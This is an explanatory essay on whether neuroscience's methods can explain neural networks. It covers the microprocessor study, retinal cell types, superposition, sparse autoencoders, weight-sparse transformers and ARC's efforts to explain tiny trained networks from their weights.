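Engineers already know how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often by moving or combining numbers held in small stores called registers. Then it fetches the next instruction. One module does the arithmetic and contains adders built from logic gates, each made from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead towards this description.

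| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, such as transistors that hold a state | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling transistors one at a time | 1,560 that all three games needed, and 186 that only one game needed | The transistors have general functions, not game-specific ones |
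| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences | The examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Looking for joint activity among 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs but strong ones across the group, as in neurons | What the transistors compute |
| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
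| Testing whether one region's activity predicts another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | The chip's clock, and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes instructions |

The 186 transistors do simple jobs that one game happened to need and the others did not, though Jonas and Kording joke that one might be a "Donkey Kong transistor". The test was also crude. The simulator disabled each transistor by forcing it permanently on, which is an unnatural state and differs from removing it, and a game passed if it drew its first frame.

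The inputs were also narrow. Jonas and Kording could see all of the chip's activity, but they simulated only the start of each game, and they point out that much of what the chip can do would never have appeared in the data. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum, throughout the test.

They conclude that unlimited data would not be enough to understand the brain. They add that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". The chip has a short explanation, which electrical engineering students learn. So the study shows that common methods can miss an explanation even with complete data, but it gives no reason to think that a system we have complete data on might have no explanation.

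### Is the chip a fair test?

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that some people loved an early presentation of this work, while others accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". His reasons were that brains evolved, behave variably, have backup circuits and change as they learn, and that in a brain "the software is the hardware".

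The point about software seems right to me. A game is a program stored outside the chip, so nobody could find Donkey Kong by studying the transistors alone. A brain or a trained network holds what it has learned in its own connections, so a search for parts specific to one behaviour was less likely to succeed in the chip than it would be in either of them. But variability and backup circuits make a brain harder to analyse than the chip, so they are no reason to expect the same methods to work better in a brain.

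The neuroscientist Michael Lewicki told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure does not mean a whole field with decades and specialized tools will fail. He agreed that data alone are not enough, and compared neuroscience to astronomy when astronomers had catalogued the planets' motions but could not explain them.

Benster points out that Jonas and Kording left out an important kind of experiment. They disabled transistors, but they did not set the inputs of a small group to chosen values and watch its output. A group that outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1 is a logic gate called NAND. After identifying the gates, a researcher could test small sets of them, find the adders and work upwards with the help of the wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording had all the access they needed for this, so the problem in their study was their choice of methods. Benster is less sure that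 the approach would work in a brain, because nobody knows whether a brain divides neatly into modules. An artificial network may not divide neatly either, since training rewards performance and not tidy organization.

Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, applies the chip study to AI but draws too strong a conclusion. Seol compares the chip's 3,510 transistors with the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, an early large language model, and argues that if the small system is hard to interpret even with complete knowledge of it, the large one must be harder. But people who know what to look for can interpret the chip. Seol argues more convincingly that researchers need a theory of which structures do which jobs. Jonas and Kording similarly write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that microprocessors contain them.

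### Testing the methods on artificial networks

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes artificial networks as a better test of those tools than the chip. Their units combine weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and the networks get their abilities from training. Nobody knows in advance what method a trained network uses. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who already know the answer may steer their analysis towards it without noticing.

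Researchers still need some way to check the result. In Lindsay's example, a network recognizes handwritten digits in noisy images, and an analysis might separate its activity into patterns that depend on the digit and patterns that depend on the noise. This interpretation is plausible but untested until a researcher removes the noise-related patterns and sees whether the network recognizes digits better. Lindsay would grade each method by its outcome, from no interpretable result, to an interpretation too vague to test, to a clear prediction, to a prediction that an experiment confirms.

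The paper is a proposal, but it cites earlier tests that cast doubt on some of neuroscience's assumptions and methods. Several studies of artificial networks found that units' selectivity for one kind of stimulus mattered much less for performance than neuroscientists might expect, and that strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. Neuroscientists have often assumed that a cell that responds strongly to one kind of stimulus is important for processing it. Another study examined a popular way to compare two systems, which is to check whether they treat the same inputs as similar. The outcome depended partly on features of the networks unrelated to their function. Analysing how activity changed over time gave more consistent results.

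*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, what steps it follows and what physical parts carry them out. A cash register computes sums. It might add the digits from right to left and carry, and its parts might be gears or silicon. Most of the methods in the chip study produced facts about the parts, and Marr's distinction helps to describe what they missed. According to the paper, interpretability research has also concentrated on the parts, with some work on the steps and rather little on what a network is computing.

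### The case for optimism

Some people still expect full access to make networks much easier to explain than brains. They argue that neuroscience has made slow progress because its experiments are time-consuming, noisy and incomplete, and Olah's list of advantages shows how few of these limits apply to artificial networks. Lindsay agrees that poor access has held neuroscience back.

*The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (Pope, 2021) bases its argument on how much neuroscientists achieved without good access. Pope imagines an alien giving researchers a collection of AI systems built on unfamiliar principles. The researchers cannot copy, pause or rerun the systems. They can put at most ten electrodes into each one, the electrodes are much larger than the circuits, and all their other technology dates from the 1960s. Although most people would predict little progress, James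 Olds and Peter Milner were working under conditions like these in 1953 when they discovered that a current through certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward. Ten years later, Robert Heath reported similar results in people.

Brains did not evolve to be easy to interpret, so Pope concludes that capable AI systems could be much more interpretable than they are now, especially if their makers aimed for it. If researchers learned this much through ten electrodes, they should learn far more with full access to an artificial network.

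This evidence is weaker than it looks, because finding a place where a current acts as a reward does not come close to explaining how the brain learns from rewards. Pope counts a system as interpretable if people can influence it predictably, which is a lower standard than having a short description that predicts what the system does. Pope also suggests that brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks of similar size, perhaps because their connections are sparser. Brains also have to survive injury, so neighbouring cells may do similar jobs, which would help a large electrode have a clear effect. If so, some of neuroscience's early success came from how brains are built, and researchers who study artificial networks cannot count on the same advantage.

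When an explanation of a brain fails, researchers can blame an unrecorded region or an unmeasured chemical, but researchers with full access to an artificial network cannot blame missing measurements. Lindsay expects the difficulties of these network researchers to teach neuroscientists that "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck".

Access helps most once somebody has a hypothesis. To test the prediction about the ganglion cell gc31-56, for instance, a physiologist would first have to find a living cell of that type. A similar prediction about a unit in an artificial network might take a few minutes to test, and if it failed, the researcher could try another the same day. Access helps less with finding the right hypothesis. The simulated chip produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, but none of the analyses revealed that it contained an adder.

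## Whether single parts have readable roles

Good hypotheses about a system are easier to find when its parts are easy to recognize and each has a definite role. The retina has an advantage here over most artificial networks because its neurons belong to types, so someone who works out what one cell does has usually learned something about thousands of others.

### Types and mosaics

Cells of one type have similar shapes and branch at similar depths in the retina. They also tend to be evenly spaced, in a pattern called a mosaic. In many types the branches of neighbouring cells hardly overlap, so the cells cover the retina like tiles on a floor, as *Neuronal Migration and Lamination in the Vertebrate Retina* explains. According to *Retinal self-organization*, regular spacing lets the retina process light evenly and leaves no holes in the visual field.

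In the *Eyewire II* volume, a patch of retina one millimetre across, software found about 42,000 likely bipolar cells. Ströh and colleagues sorted 95% of them into the 15 known types, an average of about 2,700 cells per type, using only the shape and depth of their axon endings. *Comprehensive single-cell atlas of the mouse retina* grouped 147,700 bipolar cells by gene activity, almost ten times as many cells as before, and found the same 15 types and no sign of another. Shape and gene activity could have given different answers, so their agreement suggests that the types are real and not a product of the sorting method.

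The spacing of cells can also reveal a mistake in sorting them into types. *An ON-type direction-selective ganglion cell in primate retina* describes a group of ganglion cells that were spaced too irregularly to be a single type and looked more like several overlapping mosaics. Other mammals have at least three types of ON-type direction-selective cells, each preferring a different direction of motion, and the primate group also seemed to divide into three by gene activity. One of the three expressed a gene that, in mice, marks the cells that respond to upward motion.

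This check does not always work. *The mosaic of AII amacrine cell bodies in rat retina* reports that the cell bodies' arrangement is indistinguishable from a random distribution, although the AII cell is one of the best established types in the retina. The boundaries of a type can also be unclear. The A17 amacrine cells in *Eyewire II* separated into two clusters, mainly by the size of their branches, and Ströh and colleagues do not know whether these are two types or one variable type.

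A cell type also doesn't always have the same role. AII cells carry signals from the rods, but Kim and colleagues found that they were the most common amacrine cells in a block of human fovea that contained the terminals of only 24 rods, compared with 313 cones. They suggest that AII cells in the fovea work mainly in daylight. Even so, *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* reports that just 19 types account for about 97% of the ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output, in the middle part of the primate retina.

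### Copies in artificial networks

Convolutional image networks repeat each unit at every position in the picture, which gives them something like a mosaic of exact copies. They also have families of similar units, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found that each of these detectors responds to the same curve at a different angle. When they rotated an image, one detector's response faded as the next one's rose. They found curve detectors in every non-trivial image network they examined carefully, much as anatomists find starburst cells in many mammal species.

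Language models have much less of this repetition. They apply the same weights at every word of a text, so the fifth word and the fiftieth don't need separate explanations. But the thousands of units within a layer all have different weights, and no one has a catalogue of types to sort them into. Few units recur from one model to another. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared five small models trained from different random starting weights and found that only 1 to 5% of units consistently responded to the same inputs as a unit in another model.

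A unit's position in its layer doesn't help identify its role either, because reordering the units along with their weights doesn't change the model's behavior. An amacrine cell's depth, by contrast, limits which cells it can touch.

### Three features in two units

Superposition makes single units harder still to interpret. Suppose a network has to represent three features, A, B and C, with only two units, which can take negative values as many units in language models can. It can give each feature its own pattern across both units:

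| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, these patterns are three arrows from the origin, 120 degrees apart. A later unit can detect a feature by using that feature's row as its weights and replacing any negative total with zero. The B detector multiplies unit 1 by −0.5 and unit 2 by 0.87, then adds the results. If only B is present, the total is 1. If only A or only C is present, the total is −0.5, which becomes 0. All three detectors are therefore correct as long as the features appear one at a time.

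When A and B appear together, their patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and both detectors give 0.5 instead of 1. When all three features appear, they cancel out and every detector gives 0. This effect of one feature on the reading of another is called interference. It causes few errors if the features are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 0.03%. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that small trained networks learn arrangements like this when features rarely appear together.

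Suppose a researcher has only the weights and a record of what drives each unit. Unit 1 is most active when A is present, and its weight into the B detector is −0.5. A and B are unrelated, and the weight is negative because B's pattern includes a negative value for unit 1. But from this information, the researcher would naturally infer that A counts as evidence against B in the network. A does weaken the B detector when both are present, but this is a side effect of representing three features with two units.

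Larger networks have much more room for this. A layer of 1,000 units can hold many millions of directions that are all within 12 degrees of perpendicular to one another. If each direction represented a feature, any two features would interfere only slightly, but each weight could contain small contributions from a huge number of them.

### Weights that depend on convention

Even without superposition, some of what a weight file records makes no difference to behaviour. For example, a unit that replaces negative totals with zero might have an input of 2, an incoming weight of 3 and a bias of −1. Its activation is then 5, and with an outgoing weight of 4 it sends 20 to the next unit. Doubling the incoming weight and the bias and halving the outgoing weight raises the activation to 10, but the next unit still receives 20. Rescaling by any other positive factor would also leave that value unchanged,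 and the weights and bias would keep their signs.

In an attention head, signs can change as well. An attention head is the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another. One grid of weights, the value matrix, turns the activations at the earlier word into a short list of numbers, and another, the output matrix, turns that list into a contribution at the later word. Here are two versions of a very small head:

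| Weights | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Value matrix, row 1 | 1, 2 | −2, 1 |
| Value matrix, row 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Output matrix, row 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Output matrix, row 2 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |

Each row of a matrix multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights and adds them up. For the input (1, 1), the original value matrix gives (3, 4) and the rewritten one gives (−1, 4). The output matrices then turn both lists into (10, −1). The two versions also produce the same output for every other input, because only the product of the value and output matrices affects the result. The rewriting subtracted the second row of the value matrix from the first, and compensated by adding the first column of the output matrix to the second. Any other reversible mixing of the intermediate numbers would also work.

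In the rewritten head, a weight of 1 has become −2, and a weight of −1 has become 0. Whether a connection in the model excites, inhibits or even exists is therefore partly a matter of convention, and no experiment on the model's behaviour could show which version of the head is right. A retina has no exact counterpart, because whether a synapse exists is a physical fact.

People who know about the problem can easily avoid it by multiplying the two matrices together and studying the product, but interference has no such simple remedy. The problem also does not arise for units that each replace negative totals with zero, because mixing them before that step would change the result.

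### Sparse autoencoders

If single units and weights make poor parts, researchers can look for better ones. A sparse autoencoder looks for them in a network's activations. It is a small extra network with two steps:

f = max(0, Wa + b)

â = Df + c

Here a is the list of activations in one layer, and f is a much longer list of feature values. W and D are grids of weights, b and c are constants, and â is an attempted reconstruction of a from f. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make â as close to a as possible while keeping nearly all of f at zero. In the example with three features, most recorded activations would lie along the three arrows, so an autoencoder could find the arrows without anyone specifying A, B and C. People, or another language model, then try to name each feature from the texts that activate it.

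*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so the features left out much of what GPT-4 was using.

A list of features also leaves out how the model computes one from another. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes earlier work that built circuits from autoencoder features and needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Later methods can trace smaller circuits in full-size models, usually for one input at a time. According to the weight-sparse transformers paper, such circuits may reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as the model's own mechanism. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient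 Circuit Extraction* (2026) and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decompose the weights instead of activations.

### Parameter decomposition

The example with three features shows why decomposing weights could help. Suppose three inputs, one for each feature, feed the two units through the six weights in the table. A researcher can split the weights into three pieces, one each for A, B and C, that keep the weights from that input and set the rest to zero. The pieces add up exactly to the original weights, and when only A is present, the researcher can delete the other two pieces without changing how the units respond. Each piece has a clear role even though it involves both units.

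In a real network nobody knows the pieces in advance, so parameter decomposition uses training to search for them. The pieces should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and most should be unnecessary for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of this method and tested it on toy networks. One of these networks represented five features with two units, and the method recovered a separate piece for each feature.

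The difficult part is checking that the supposedly unnecessary pieces really are. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so they look irrelevant, but deleting either one alone changes the output. A later version of the method deletes pieces at random to catch such cases. With many pieces, though, random deletion may miss the most harmful combination.

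*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore uses adversarial deletion, which searches for the combination of pieces whose removal does the most damage. If the output is preserved even then, explanations of how the model handles different inputs are safer to combine. The paper applies this method to a language model and reports that the pieces are highly interpretable and that the decomposed model behaves much like the original. It also reports changing the model's algorithm by editing weights by hand, which is stronger evidence than a plausible label for a piece.

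The pieces in attention layers had specific roles, but each typically stretched across several heads. The model's designers chose the division into heads, and training apparently divided the computation differently. Briggman and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the retina, where the spokes of a single starburst cell act as separate units, though an anatomist can at least see where each spoke begins and ends.

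Parameter decomposition requires another round of training after the model is finished. The pieces it learns may also reflect what the decomposition was trained to produce rather than how the model works, a doubt that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) prefer to avoid in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*.

### Training with most weights at zero

OpenAI's weight-sparse models avoid that doubt because the parts being studied are the models' own weights. After each training step, the method sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The number kept falls gradually, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand remains. A unit with so few connections cannot easily spread one feature over many other units.

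The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the model accurate, fixing each removed unit at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

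The circuit for closing quotations has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second, which determines whether the model closes with a double or single mark.

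Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 symbols only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This account of the circuit counts as an explanation because it is short and let the researchers predict a mistake they had not yet seen.

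These examples are favourable because the team chose seemingly simple tasks to examine by hand. The main parts of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, while the parts of the bracket circuit have 283, not counting some that the team left out of its description. An essay from the same project, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, acknowledges that randomly chosen units and connections are generally much less readable than those in the selected circuits.

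The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team does not expect them ever to match the leading models. The team has tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators between their activations. When the researchers changed the quotation signal in the sparse model and translated the change for the ordinary model, it became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. The team describes this result as preliminary.

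Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether individual weights in sparse models have roles that hold across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to describe what those places had in common. In a model trained on children's stories, for example, one weight mattered mostly near words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

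To check a description, they restored the weight only in the places in the text that fitted it. If deleting the weight raises the model's error by 0.010, and restoring it in those places reduces the increase to 0.002, the description accounts for 80% of the effect. They also restored the weight only in the other places, which should recover very little. A description had to score at least 75% on both counts and apply to no more than half of the text. They repeated the check on ten new samples of text.

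| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages count only nonzero weights. Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the most influential weights in the sparse models passed. Most weights still failed, even in the best model. The test is also fairly undemanding, because it measures only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Anatomists can assign 95% of a mouse's bipolar cells to a type, although that too is easier than learning what the type does.

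### Marblestone's argument

Researchers could also ask how the system came to have its parts, rather than what each part does. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who now runs Convergent Research, thinks a connectome could be especially useful for this. In the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that language models' weights can be inspected, yet nobody can tell from them why the models are intelligent. He asks why a perfect map of the brain would do any better.

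Marblestone replies that people already have a useful description of a language model in its architecture (the overall design), learning rule, starting weights and training data. Marblestone describes the circuit for a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, as "some incredibly complicated learned pattern", and thinks interpretability may never fully capture such things. Marblestone wants to describe brains by their design and learning rules too. The slide deck *Integrating Deep Learning and Neuroscience* quotes Greg Wayne of DeepMind making a similar point, that what a trained network computes is easier to predict from its cost function (the measure of error that training reduces) than from its connections.

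Patel objects that engineers know these things about language models because they built them, not because they found them in the weights. A network's cost function and learning rule are in its training code, and the finished weight file contains neither. Brains may differ, because a brain must contain its own equivalents. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone adopts a theory by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, which divides the brain into a learning subsystem, including the cortex, and a steering subsystem, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem is mostly innate and sends the reward signals that shape what the rest of the brain learns. Under this theory, a map of a whole brain would include the circuits that produce these signals.

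The fruit fly gives some support to this idea. It has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind signals to different compartments of the fly's centre for learning by association. Researchers can see this arrangement in a wiring map, but nothing comparable appears in the weights of a network trained with 20 different rewards.

The distribution of cell types is indirect evidence for Byrnes's theory. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) reports that the cortex and other learning regions mostly repeat the same few types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. It argues that learning regions can grow by adding copies, but that every innate drive or reflex needs its own specialized circuit. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because a region could need many cell types for reasons unrelated to reward.

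In the interview with Patel, Marblestone describes a connectome as a large set of constraints that would help to choose between existing theories. Marblestone does not claim that anyone could simply read a learning rule from the map, and accepts that even a map with the molecules labelled would not supply the strengths of the synapses. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose spending $150 million over five years to map five brains, from male and female mice, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Comparing animals with such different social lives might show which reward circuits go with which behaviour.

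### The argument applied to the retina

The retina is a test case for the claim that design is visible in wiring. Genes and early development build most of its circuits, and it has many cell types in a thin sheet of tissue, so it resembles the steering regions more than the cortex. Maps of its wiring reveal a lot of design, including the list of bipolar cell types, the layers where they end and the specific contacts between cell types. A language model's weight file has no comparable list of parts.

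But the maps did not show what that design was for. The starburst wiring alone, for example, did not reveal that the circuit detects motion. The AII cell has similar connections in the mouse retina, which is full of rods, and in the human fovea, which has hardly any, yet its main function probably differs between the two.

Studying the retina cannot test the claim about reward signals. Retinal cells release dopamine, but it helps the retina adjust to changes in light, and no retinal circuit is known to train the others. What they compute was mostly determined by evolution, which favoured animals that saw well, and the tissue contains no record of the selection criteria. So even if retinal maps explain little, a map of the hypothalamus might explain a good deal about how a mouse learns.

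The developers of a language model already know its architecture, training data and cost function, the equivalents of what Marblestone hopes to learn about the brain. Yet the model remains mostly unexplained. The training recipe determines the model's behaviour, but the surest way to find out what behaviour it produces is to train the model again.

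## Explaining small networks whose every weight is known

A large language model may be hard to explain simply because it has so many weights. If a network has only a few hundred, anyone can print them all on a page and run the network millions of times in an afternoon. If nobody can explain it even then, the reason is neither its size nor missing data.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical ways to predict what AI systems will do, released *AlgZoo* in January 2026. It is a collection of small networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each of which has learned a simple task. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 weights. ARC has also put a lot of work into understanding one with 432 weights, but has not succeeded.

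### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.3, 1.9, −0.4, 1.2, the right answer is the fourth position. The network reads the numbers one at a time and updates its hidden units after each:

new h = max(0, Wh + ux)

Here x is the latest number, and h lists the hidden units' activations, which all start at zero. The weights in u connect the input to the hidden units, and those in W connect the hidden units to one another and to themselves. After the last number, a third set of weights, V, turns h into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer.

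A network with d hidden units and n inputs has d + d² + nd weights, so one with two hidden units and two inputs has ten. The inputs are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and ARC wants to explain why the network usually gives the right answer.

### Mechanistic estimates and surprise

The easy way to find a network's accuracy is to run it on thousands of random lists and count the right answers. This method, called sampling, gives a good estimate but doesn't explain why the network is that accurate. ARC wants a mechanistic estimate, which deduces the accuracy from the weights.

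ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a program that outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs someone tries. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the program nearly always outputs 1, but a mechanistic estimate can count only those hundred inputs until someone finds a reason in the program's structure to expect the same output on the others.

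A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. For example, before any analysis, one might estimate that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways. The simpler way is to compare an estimate's error with the error of sampling that uses the same amount of computing. The other is called surprise accounting.

Surprise accounting measures an explanation in bits. A check with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit, and a match that had one chance in 2,048 adds 11 (2¹¹ = 2,048). The total includes every surprising fact the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC compares this total with the number of bits of selection that training needed to find the weights. If the total is no larger, ARC considers the network fully understood. A larger total suggests that the explanation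 treats several facts with a common cause as separate coincidences.

### Ten weights

The ten-weight network is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. ARC simplified it by rescaling the units so that the input weights became exactly 1 and −1, which does not change the network's answers. The other weights then fit a pattern, which ARC used to build a perfect version by hand.

| Weights | Trained network | Hand-built network |
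|---|---|---|
| From the input to units 1 and 2 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| From units 1 and 2 to unit 1 | Between −1 and 0; at least 1 | −1, 1 |
| From units 1 and 2 to unit 2 | At least 1; between −1 and 0 | 1, −1 |
| From units 1 and 2 to the first position's score | Positive, negative | 1, −1 |
| From units 1 and 2 to the second position's score | Negative, positive | −1, 1 |

Suppose the hand-built network receives 3 and then 5. After the 3, unit 1 is at 3 and unit 2 is at 0, because its input of −3 is below zero. When the 5 arrives, unit 1 gets −3 + 5 = 2 and unit 2 gets 3 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly outputs the first position. If the 5 comes first, unit 2 ends at 2, and the network outputs the second position. Unit 1 measures how far the second number exceeds the first, and unit 2 measures how far the first exceeds the second.

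The trained network does nearly the same. When the two numbers are far apart, only one unit is active at the end, and the pattern in the table guarantees the right answer. When they are close, both units are active, and the network in effect multiplies each number by a coefficient and compares the results. The coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost the same.

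The error rate follows from this. On a plot of the first number against the second, every direction from the origin is equally likely, and the mistakes lie in two thin slivers along the diagonal that together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is about 6.28 radians, so the network should be wrong on roughly one list in 13,000 (2,048 × 6.28). ARC reports that this is very close to the measured rate, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples to estimate as precisely.

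The explanation relies on 40 bits of surprise:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring sign | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four cases where one unit is active | 4 |
| That the coefficients nearly match in both cases where two units are active | 22 |

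ARC thinks training plausibly needed about this much selection because it had to make the coefficients almost equal, though this has not been measured. The explanation would also pass most other tests, since it is short (the network subtracts one number from the other) and predicts both when and how often the network fails.

### From 32 weights to 432

ARC could check every combination of active and inactive units in the ten-weight network. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. A list of so many checks would also contain far more surprise than training could have put into the weights.

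The 32-weight network has four hidden units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC found that it has approximate symmetries, meaning groups of cases that work in almost the same way, and used them to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smaller network. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is right 99.99% of the time.

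The 432-weight network has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Here ARC looked for features instead of checking cases. It found five units with few strong connections, so it could read their roles from the weights. Two of these, units 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. With slightly tidied weights, they follow these rules:

new unit 2 = unit 2 + unit 4

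new unit 4 = max(0, x − unit 2 − unit 4)

| Latest number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Unit 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest one exceeds it. Their sum is therefore the largest number so far, or zero if every number was negative.

The other three readable units measure how far the latest number falls short of the largest. Unit 7 takes the maximum over the whole list so far, unit 6 leaves out the second-latest number, and unit 1 leaves out the third-latest. Leaving a number out is useful because it changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC hand-built a network that does this for all ten positions and is right 99% of the time.

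However, the hand-built network needs 22 hidden units, and the trained one has only 16. ARC could not match most of the trained units to hand-built ones, and most of the 11 it had not deciphered have many strong connections. Tidying the weights also introduces small errors, which matter more as the units become more complicated. ARC therefore knows a method that would work and has found part of something similar in the trained network, but it cannot deduce the 95.3% from the weights.

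### Later attempts

ARC challenged other researchers to match sampling at estimating this network's accuracy, using the same amount of computation. ARC would consider success a major breakthrough.

One of the readers who made progress found that the signals four of the units receive from the other hidden units depend almost entirely on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. A simple formula using these three quantities accounted for about 99% of the variation in those signals. But the reader had not looked at ten of the other units and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

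Another reader, Martin Keane, divided the units into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons", with three special cases. Removing almost any unit badly reduced the network's accuracy. Setting every number except the largest two to zero raised accuracy to 100%, so the smaller numbers apparently cause the mistakes. Further analysis showed that the activations followed a spiral over time, and the angle indicated a position in the list. A smaller adjustment depended on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

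This mechanism is plausible, but it came partly from watching the network run. A reply pointed out that a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce such patterns from the weights. Later work in the discussion broke the calculation into simple linear steps but did not estimate the network's accuracy.

No full solution seems to have appeared since. In his talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* on 31 August 2026, Jacob Hilton of ARC still described these networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" and presented matching sampling as a practical intermediate target (Hilton, 2026).

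Researchers have done better with networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) predicts a network's average output by calculating statistics of the activations layer by layer. ARC reports that this beats sampling for wide networks but breaks down as they get deeper, and is offering at least $100,000 in prizes for improvements. Researchers hope to adapt such techniques to follow a network through training. For now the techniques explain little about trained networks, because a network with random weights has no learned method to find.

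### Is matching sampling too strict?

Sampling is hard to match because it takes so little computation. One run of the 432-weight network takes about 2,900 multiplications. Ten thousand runs take about 29 million, which a laptop can do in well under a second, and they usually give the network's accuracy to within a few tenths of a percentage point. A mechanistic estimate has to be at least that accurate without using more computation.

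Few explanations in biology would meet ARC's standard. The account of starburst cells explains why some ganglion cells respond to motion in only one direction, but it does not predict how often their responses are wrong, so even the retina's best understood circuit would count as unexplained.

ARC asks for more because it wants to predict failures too rare to show up in samples. *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three independent faults, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the faults were independent could measure each separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the estimated probabilities. An explanation without numbers would not allow this calculation.

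In another way, ARC's standard is too lenient. Under it, an explanation can be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it to make good estimates. Such an explanation might make AI systems safer without helping anyone understand how they work.

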